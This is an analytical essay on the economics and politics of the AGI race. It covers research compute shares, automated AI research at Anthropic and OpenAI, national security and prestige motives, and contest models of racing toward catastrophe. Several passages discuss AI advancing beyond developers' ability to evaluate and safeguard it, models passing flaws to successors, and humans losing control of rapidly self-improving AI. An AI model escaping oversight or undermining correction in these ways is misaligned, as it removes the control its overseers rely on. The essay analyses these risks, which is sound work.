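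The most visible part of research computing is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that the company releases. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the cost of this run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of renting a chip. For example, a run on 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $346 million, and all three numbers are within the ranges that Epoch AI considered likely. For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated how many calculations the training took and converted that into a cost.

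Final training runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (text and other material that models generate to train other models), and models that OpenAI had not released. Some of those models may have come out after Epoch AI's cut-off in early 2025. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the calculation than of the spending.

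Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had just sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, though both companies spent far less than OpenAI, with MiniMax spending $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's does not. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu leave the question open because they have figures for only three companies, with wide margins of error.

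If followers can copy cheaply, it is less obvious why any developer pays to explore first. A developer that expected only ordinary sales could let a rival find out what works, then sell a similar model a few months later at a fraction of the cost. The commercial explanation is that customers pay a premium for the best model, and that a few months of this premium are worth billions of dollars. But a developer would also explore first if it expected the research to lead to something worth much more than those sales, so its research budget is consistent with either motive.

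### Models that nobody can buy

A developer's decision not to sell a model doesn't by itself show a motive other than sales. The developer might hold the model back because it is unsafe or costs too much to run. It might also use a large, expensive model to generate training data for a smaller one that it does sell, so that the unsold model still contributes to sales. A clearer sign of another motive would be a developer keeping its best model for its own researchers after it could have sold the model safely and profitably, while customers had to use a weaker one.

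The subject of a developer's research is also evidence of what drives it. Work on making a model cheaper to run has an obvious buyer, but work on a system that invents and tests new ways of training models has no obvious buyer outside the AI industry. A developer that moved computing power to the second kind of work from the first during a shortage would be putting its own research ahead of its customers.

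AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, estimates how a leading developer might divide its computing in 2027 if it deliberately concentrated on automating AI research. Experiments would take 35 per cent, synthetic data 20 per cent, running the AI researchers themselves only 5 to 10 per cent, and outside customers about a fifth. Anthropic's paying customers already received no more than 27 per cent in the first half of 2026, which is surprisingly close, but their share had fallen largely because serving them became cheaper. To tell whether Anthropic is also concentrating on automating research, we would need to know how much computing it uses to run Claude as a researcher, and its accounts combine that with training and its staff's other uses of Claude.

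### AI that builds its successor

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing, building and training their own more capable successors. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress towards it in stages. Staff first used chatbots to write snippets of code, then agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves.

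Customers do not ask AI developers to automate AI research. A bank that buys a coding agent wants its software fixed and has little reason to care whether people or machines designed the agent. It would benefit if automated research made the agent better or cheaper, just as car buyers benefit from factory robots they never requested. The wish to automate research could therefore be no more than an ordinary company's wish to improve how it makes its product. Unlike a car, though, an improved AI researcher can work on designing the next AI researcher. The first developer to automate research might pull further ahead with each generation. This possibility makes automated research part of the AGI prize.

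Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company repeated the target in September 2026 in a post called "Research acceleration". In the same post, OpenAI claimed to have reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that people still needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

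Anthropic has published a measure, rather than a target, of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work while people supervise. It found that the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the rating, so their errors in judging research could affect the result. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

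Anthropic made a stronger statement in its amended prospectus of November 2026, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic had not yet classed any existing model as past the threshold and was still studying the data. It also reports that Anthropic admitted it had already used AI to develop models and had failed to recognise some jumps in their capability until development was over.

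Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that AI which contributes to its own research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could hurt the company's business. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that models could pass flaws on to their successors. These warnings may be premature, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose dangers early. They are still hard to read as a response to customers, since corporate buyers usually want suppliers to reduce such risks. Anthropic is accepting these risks because it expects a different kind of benefit.

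### Whether research has become faster

By September 2026, nobody had found a sustained doubling of research speed. Scientific American reported that critics were unconvinced by Anthropic's claim that AI might be close to building its own successors. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not reached that point.

The 26 per cent figure can be accurate without research being twice as fast. If the work Claude leads took researchers no time, and they spent the time saved on everything else, they would get through about 1.35 times as much work as before (1 divided by 0.74). Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double their speed. The actual gain is smaller because people have to supervise the work Claude leads.

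A shortage of computing may also slow research more than a shortage of people. If a team has to wait a week for chips to run an experiment, an AI that designs the experiment in a minute instead of a day shortens the whole process by only about a day. This is plausible because Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other exploratory work account for most research spending, though AI might also find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

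Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's best-known claim, that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its software (Fortune, 2026). Code is only one input to research, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by much more than it raised the number of products they released.

The share's growth supports the believers' case more than its current level does. The share rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months and could pass half fairly soon. But growth could slow sharply, because companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, and choosing which questions to study may be the hardest part of research to hand over. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

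Developers would not necessarily lose interest in automated research even if computing power turned out to limit it. Thousands of automated researchers would need more chips to test their ideas, so a disappointing result could lead a developer to buy more research compute.

### Is closing the loop the business plan?

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it can't keep selling chatbots and coding agents for long unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The distinction between anticipated demand and the AGI prize would then mean little at Anthropic, because it would have to pursue AGI to keep its customers.

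The passages that other commentators quote from the prospectus are milder. *Anthropic Has No Moat*, a sceptical post by the software developer Lasn, quotes Anthropic's description of a strategy that "prioritizes model capability as a principal source of differentiation". A company can follow that strategy with human researchers if its models stay ahead. The warnings about AI that contributes to its own development show that Anthropic already depends on Claude for research and expects to depend on it more. These passages support the view that Anthropic needs leading models and plans to build them with a great deal of help from AI. Mowshowitz's further claim, that Anthropic expects to lose unless AI can do the whole job, is his interpretation.

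One of Anthropic's promises also fits poorly with a plan to remove people from AI research. According to Inc. Russia, the company committed to keeping people involved in developing AI even if full automation became technically possible, and was considering adding this to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those people would limit the pace of research if they chose the experiments and checked the results, but would barely slow it if they only approved a finished model.

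David Hsu, a Wharton School professor who studies technology companies, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. His description doesn't depend on Mowshowitz's reading, because ordinary product development at Anthropic already leads to more autonomous systems.

### A customer inside the company

When Anthropic uses Claude to improve Claude, it is both buyer and seller. This use is real demand for computing, though it doesn't appear in sales figures, and other companies can't satisfy it by buying something else.

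Narrow AI tools for fields such as medicine and finance are not a substitute for an automated AI researcher. Even if every hospital had an excellent tool for reading scans, every bank had one for detecting fraud, and every law firm had one for searching contracts, a developer that wanted an automated researcher would want it as much as before. None of these tools could look at a disappointing training run, suggest explanations, write the code to test them and decide what to try next. That job is open-ended and takes many steps, so a system that could do it would be a general agent.

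Some companies are building narrow tools that can help with parts of AI development. The Information reported in June 2026 that the start-up Ricursive had raised $300 million to make AI tools for designing AI chips. These tools are narrow, but their customers would be in the AI industry, and better chips would make research faster. Supplying more such tools would speed up the race.

Investors will also fund the aim directly, backing companies that have no established product to sell. The Information also reported that Recursive Superintelligence, which hopes to use AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million, and that Inherent had raised $50 million for similar work. The month before, OpenAI had sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement, which researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

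But these sums are small compared with what the large developers spend. Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million would have paid for about 20 days of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026, and most of the money for that computing came from customers. A developer may want to automate research regardless of outside demand, but without customers it would need far more from investors than these start-ups have raised to pursue that aim on Anthropic's scale.

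## National security and prestige

Governments want AGI partly because they fear that a hostile country will build it first, a motive that customers and most investors do not share. If that fear drives the race, a state might support developers even if their customers lost interest. Company leaders appeal to the same fear. Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China do.

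### The argument for racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this argument before rejecting it. They identify four premises:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
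4. Another country is racing to AGI, or probably will.

The conclusion is that a country should avoid slowing its own developers and should try to slow its rival's. The argument depends on all four premises. If AGI were forty years away, there would be no hurry. If it gave only a modest advantage, the country that came second could recover. If a country's rivals were not racing, it could take its time.

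Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may be feasible soon. Even if they are wrong, the premise can influence a government whose officials believe it.

The claim that AGI gives a decisive advantage assumes that AGI would automate most labour, that the extra labour would speed up growth and technology, and that a country far ahead in both could overwhelm the others militarily. Each step takes time, and the leader has to stay well ahead throughout. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

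Leads in AI have been short so far. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the leading country might have only that long to turn better software into dominance over a rival with nuclear weapons. Military strength still depends on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, and even with better software, factories take time to build. The rival could also copy or steal the leader's models. Most AI companies are thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced states. If China can steal American models, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress.

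Recursive self-improvement is the best reply to these objections, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This risk makes racing less attractive but does not rule out a decisive advantage. A government that thought it had a 70 per cent chance of keeping control might still prefer that gamble to letting a rival try.

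Few people dispute that a hostile country with a decisive advantage would be dangerous, but it is less clear that winning the race would make a country safe. Even an AGI that did what its users intended could help a small group seize power. A rival that expected to be dominated would also have a reason to attack first, by sabotaging or bombing data centres. The more firmly governments believe that AGI is decisive, the greater this danger is for any country that gets close to it. An AI race could also weaken nuclear deterrence, for example if better intelligence revealed where submarines were hiding and made a first strike more tempting.

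For this reason, the same belief can support holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called mutually assured AI malfunction, under which each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They think it could delay superintelligence, but not permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make it possible to build such systems without huge, easily targeted data centres. If projects became too secure to sabotage quietly, the powers would have to threaten missile strikes instead.

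Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, also deny that countries were racing to AGI. Governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were open. They worry that if a country acts on the belief that its rival is racing, it could cause the rival to race. But they do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, which is the situation advocates of racing usually describe.

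### What Washington has paid for

Aguirre claims that nations cite economic and scientific leadership in public but privately see AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check private views, but they can compare how governments fund AGI with how they funded nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The closest program to follow was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a year later. The executive order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes America as in a race for global technology dominance in AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to ExecutiveGov. However, the mission does not require trying to build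 AGI, because its purpose, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), is to use AI for scientific discovery by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo indicate what a government will spend on a technology it considers strategically vital. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when the paper was written. The same share of today's economy, which is worth around $32 trillion, is nearly $130 billion. Levin and Maas expected an AGI project on that scale to be effectively beyond the means of private companies, but Moody's forecasts that the big cloud companies will spend about six times that $130 billion in 2026.

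Direct public funding of frontier developers is small compared with what they spend on computing. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million would have paid for about 16 days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

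Governments also support AI companies through tax breaks. The 2025 tax law let American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which is worth a great deal to those buying chips for data centres. But the deduction is available to other industries too, so it is poor evidence that the government is funding AGI out of fear of China.

National security has so far been a weak source of funding for the race, but it could suddenly become a strong one. Levin and Maas argue that public money becomes useful once researchers have broken a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. In 1932, no budget would have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because nobody knew what to spend the money on, but by 1942 physicists did. If officials came to believe that AGI had reached the same point, the incentive to race could change within months, even if they had shown little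 interest before.

### When security policy holds a developer back

The US government obstructed Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, twice in 2026. It would have been reluctant to do so if its main aim were to reach AGI first.

The first dispute was about the Pentagon contract: Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have had to cut commercial ties with it. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the designation was "illegal and baseless" (Mondaq,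 *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different rule. The 2-1 majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

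The second dispute was over who could use Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company responded by switching the models off for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

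These disputes do not prove that officials dismiss AGI, since a government that expected AI to decide wars would care who could use it and whether a supplier could veto a mission. But such a government would also want to keep Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon instead began removing them. The episode was a small test of how much defence sales matter to the race. Losing a contract worth at most $200 million did little visible damage to a company that earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, so defence sales were not what kept Anthropic in the race.

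### Whether China is racing to AGI

American arguments for racing usually name China as the rival. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it pursuing a race to AGI.

China's main AI policy since then has focused on spreading the use of AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for using AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods and public services. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models somewhat behind the frontier, if they were cheap and reliable.

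China's emphasis on adoption may partly reflect its limited supply of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. A government that wanted to race to AGI might still put adoption first while it waited for better chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do aim to build AGI, but their money has come mainly from business rather than the state. The national AI fund that Beijing set up in early 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of the 380 billion yuan that Alibaba alone promised to spend over three years. Local governments also subsidise computing, and the state could be funding a secret military project that does not appear in public figures.

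Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the main factor deciding whether the United States or China wins the AI race will be whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. If he is right, the two countries are competing for something closer to a software market than a decisive military advantage, and the winner need not build AGI first. Smith had a commercial reason to define winning this way, though that doesn't make him wrong. Microsoft sells cloud computing around the world, and he was criticising limits on exporting the chips it needs abroad.

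Recent American policy fits both the idea of a race to AGI and the idea of a race for commercial advantage. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. The rule took effect three days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, which would let Microsoft keep expanding abroad. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That offer makes more sense if the aim is to keep a commercial lead than if he expects AGI within that time and thinks that computing power will decide who gets it.

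The two governments have also started talking about AI risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a dialogue that would meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's expectation that they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and reports a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that both leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). None of this proves that either side has stopped racing, since the United States and the Soviet Union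 kept building missiles after they opened a hotline in 1963.

### A shield from regulation, and an argument for firms

Security arguments seem to do more to protect developers from regulation than to fund them. The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing rules that it thought were holding American AI back. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. His June 2026 order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. The order also responds to the security risks of new models by offering the government an early look at them, but the final version cut the maximum period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, as GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government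 Preview of AI Models* reports.

The White House accord of September 2026 follows the same approach. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The promises are not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Days later, Trump created an interagency group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group must also report on AI's risks within 120 days.

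Rivalry with China is only one reason for this light regulation. The administration also expects AI to bring growth and investment, and the industry would lobby against strict rules even if China had no AI labs. If fear of China vanished, regulation would probably remain somewhat light, but this would be harder to defend, because an official who wanted to delay a dangerous model by three months would no longer have to explain why the delay wouldn't let China win.

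Companies also use the national security argument when it serves their commercial interests. In its 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI argued that restricting the use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. OpenAI would save money if the government agreed, because it could avoid paying copyright holders such as film studios. The timing also suggests that China was not the original motive for pursuing AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing it years before the US-China commission proposed its programme, and Altman named Google as the rival in his 2015 email to Musk.

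Some executives may still believe the argument, and Anthropic has acted on it. In September 2025, it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision suggests that fear of China influences whom Anthropic sells to, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would spend less on research if China had no AI industry, since OpenAI and Google would still be competing with it.

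### Prestige

Prestige is the standing that people, companies or states gain when others see them succeed. Researchers want credit from their peers for discoveries, while companies want a reputation that attracts staff and customers. States want other states to treat them as great powers. Prestige is easy to confuse with other motives because it is also useful. A famous laboratory hires better researchers, and a country that looks powerful may deter attacks.

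Researchers can win prestige without pursuing AGI. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a narrow tool. Being first to AGI might bring greater fame, but a scientist who mainly wanted recognition would have good reason to work on bounded problems that other scientists care about.

AlphaGo, another DeepMind system, shows how a company's achievement can become a matter of national prestige. It beat the leading player Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China announced a plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. If he is right, the reaction was partly about prestige, because a Go program is not itself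 a security threat. But security officials could also have been alarmed by what the same methods might do elsewhere.

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) addresses a similar problem by comparing three explanations. In the security model, states build the bomb because a foreign threat leaves them no better protection. In the domestic politics model, they build it because it serves scientists, military services or politicians at home. In the norms model, they build it because it symbolises a modern and important state. France had a security reason, since it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris. But other European countries faced the same Soviet threat without building a bomb, and French leaders openly linked theirs to national greatness.

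Sagan wrote about weapons that governments paid for and controlled, so his models do not fully apply to products that companies build and sell, but they are still a guide to what to look for.

| Main motive | What one would expect in AI | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Secrecy, heavy public spending, strict limits on a rival's chips | Chip controls, but small public budgets and talk of selling China older chips |
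| Domestic politics | Policies that help particular firms or officials, even without a clear security gain | Light regulation; retaliation against Anthropic, as one court found |
| Prestige | Publicity, boasts and rankings | The "super intelligence" label and summit speeches |

Secrecy is the most useful of these signs, because prestige needs an audience, while secrecy often helps security. The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret but broadcast the Moon landing to the world. Races for prestige and races for security also end differently. American astronauts stopped going to the Moon in 1972, three years after the first landing, whereas the American nuclear stockpile kept growing for two decades after the first bomb. An AI race for prestige might therefore slow down once the world accepted that somebody had won. However, AGI has no agreed definition, so a country that lost could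 deny that the race was over.

The renaming of AI looks most like a bid for prestige. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. The new name covers AI in general, so it doesn't imply that anyone has built AI far beyond human ability, and it has no military value. The White House said in its statement on the change that American scientists had given the field its old name, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States was proud to be the world leader in superintelligence and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

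Xi seeks a different kind of prestige. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he offered developing countries open-source AI and technical support, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Giving models away makes little sense for a state that hopes to dominate others by being the only one with AGI. It can win influence and customers, though, and Chinese companies with fewer chips may find it easier to compete this way than by being first.

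These governments spend almost nothing to boast about AI models because companies pay for them. Prestige may therefore explain much of what leaders say about AI but little of what developers spend. Restraint could also bring prestige. Sagan argued that after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, building a bomb increasingly made a state look like an outlaw, and that this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Ukraine also received security assurances and money in return, but Russia later invaded it.

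## How rivalry between developers sustains the race

Governments pay for very little of the race, and the executives who run it often say their competitors keep them from slowing down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every other developer would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an economics study of when competing firms can stop, opens with that exchange.

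If the two men meant what they said, rivalry explains part of their speed. But a developer wouldn't try to beat its competitors if winning were worth nothing. Competition makes it spend more on something it already wants, such as customers or the AGI prize, so the value of winning limits how much racing competition can cause.

### How much rivals spend

Economists often study this kind of competition as a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no spending is refunded. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) mentions competition in research and development as one use of contest models.

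A developer that spends x to win a prize worth V, while its rivals together spend R, wins with probability x/(x + R), so its expected profit is V·x/(x + R) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V·R/(x + R)² = 1. With n identical developers, each one's rivals together spend (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes (n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1. Each developer therefore spends x = (n − 1)V/n².

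With two competing developers, each spends a quarter of the prize, and with ten, each spends 9 per cent. Each developer spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises from half the prize to nine tenths of it. A sole developer spends nothing, because it wins anyway. The formula covers only spending meant to beat rivals, and in reality a sole developer would still have to pay to build the technology.

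Suppose four developers compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, made up of $400 billion in profit from products and $600 billion from AGI. Each spends 3/16 of the prize, or $187.5 billion. If narrow tools took half the product profit, the prize would shrink to $800 billion and each developer would want to spend $150 billion.

On the removal test, products account for $75 billion of the original $187.5 billion, and the AGI prize for the other $112.5 billion. Removing the rivals would eliminate the whole $187.5 billion, so listing rivalry as a third driver would count every dollar twice.

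Developers can't always spend as much as they want. Suppose each has only $100 billion to spend, $60 billion from sales and $40 billion from investors. If narrow tools halve sales as well as product profit, each can spend only $70 billion.

| Case | Prize | Each wants to spend | Each can find | Each spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No narrow tools, unlimited cash | $1,000bn | $187.5bn | No limit | $187.5bn |
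| Narrow tools, unlimited cash | $800bn | $150bn | No limit | $150bn |
| No narrow tools, limited cash | $1,000bn | $187.5bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| Narrow tools, limited cash | $800bn | $150bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| Narrow tools, investors fill the gap | $800bn | $150bn | $100bn | $100bn |

When cash is limited, the tools slow the race by reducing the money available, so they have no effect if investors replace the missing $30 billion. Investors who believe in the AGI prize would have good reason to replace it. When each of the four developers spends $70 billion, one more dollar adds about $2.14 to a developer's expected winnings, compared with $1.88 when each spends $100 billion. Investors who thought the AGI prize was worthless would expect only 54 cents from that dollar and would refuse to provide it.

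Lack of cash constrains OpenAI, whose customers cover less than half its costs, more than it constrains Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Anthropic has been shorter of chips than of money, so if it lost customers, it could use the chips that had served them for research.

### What the simple contest assumes

The proportional rule is a convenient assumption. In some other contests, such as an auction where every bidder pays its bid, the highest spender always wins. Identical rivals in such an auction together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. A market that reliably rewarded the best model would therefore produce a more expensive race than the formula predicts.

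The effect of a smaller prize also depends on how quickly costs rise with effort. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models races in which swimmers can save energy by following one another. In the model, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and effort rises only with the square root of the prize. If the same held for AI developers, cutting the prize from $1,000 billion to $800 billion would still reduce each developer's spending by a fifth, but its research effort would fall by only about 11 per cent. AI research may well behave like this, since the last billion dollars of computing usually buys less progress than the first.

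The prize V should also include only what the winner gets beyond what the losers get. Even a large market gives developers little reason to race if second place earns nearly as much as first. If the four developers split the $400 billion of product profit equally whatever their ranking, only the AGI prize would be at stake, and each would spend $112.5 billion. Narrow tools would then not reduce how much developers want to spend, although they could still reduce the cash available. Some of the real product profit clearly does depend on rank, because customers pay extra for the best model and switch easily.

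### Races that can end in disaster

The simple contest leaves out the possibility that racing destroys the prize. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added that danger, assuming that the first advanced AI would be so powerful that every team would want to be the one to build it. In its model, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, but if its AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

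Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and another has 0.5. If the weaker team gives up safety entirely, it scores 0.5. The stronger team can then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which means at least a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Enmity here means how much a team would mind a rival's victory. Altman's 2015 email to Musk expressed a mild version of it, arguing that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. Enmity makes losing worse, so it can sustain racing even when the winner would earn little money.

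In the Chicago working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises. Above a "critical market size", firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

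"Market size" here almost certainly means the number of firms, not the volume of sales. According to the abstract, extra resources lower risk until the market reaches a critical size and raise it beyond that. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which is part of the authors' university, summarizes the result as extra resources improving safety in some markets, especially those with fewer players. The result therefore concerns a crowded industry and doesn't imply that greater demand for AI products makes firms reckless.

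Dziuda's explanation for racing at a loss is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns a similar thought into algebra for two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI. If AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each side D, the payoffs are:

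- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose V is 50, I is 10, D is 500 and the AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe. Deploying first is worth 40 − 100 − 10 = −70, while letting the rival go first is worth −100, so each player deploys despite expecting to lose 70. If the disaster were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −170 and −200, and each would still deploy. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

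The result depends on leaving out a third option, in which neither side deploys and both get zero, which is much better than −70. Tan omits it because he or she assumes the race is already under way, with a rival that will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result by letting the players choose before the race began. In their model, cooperation is stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

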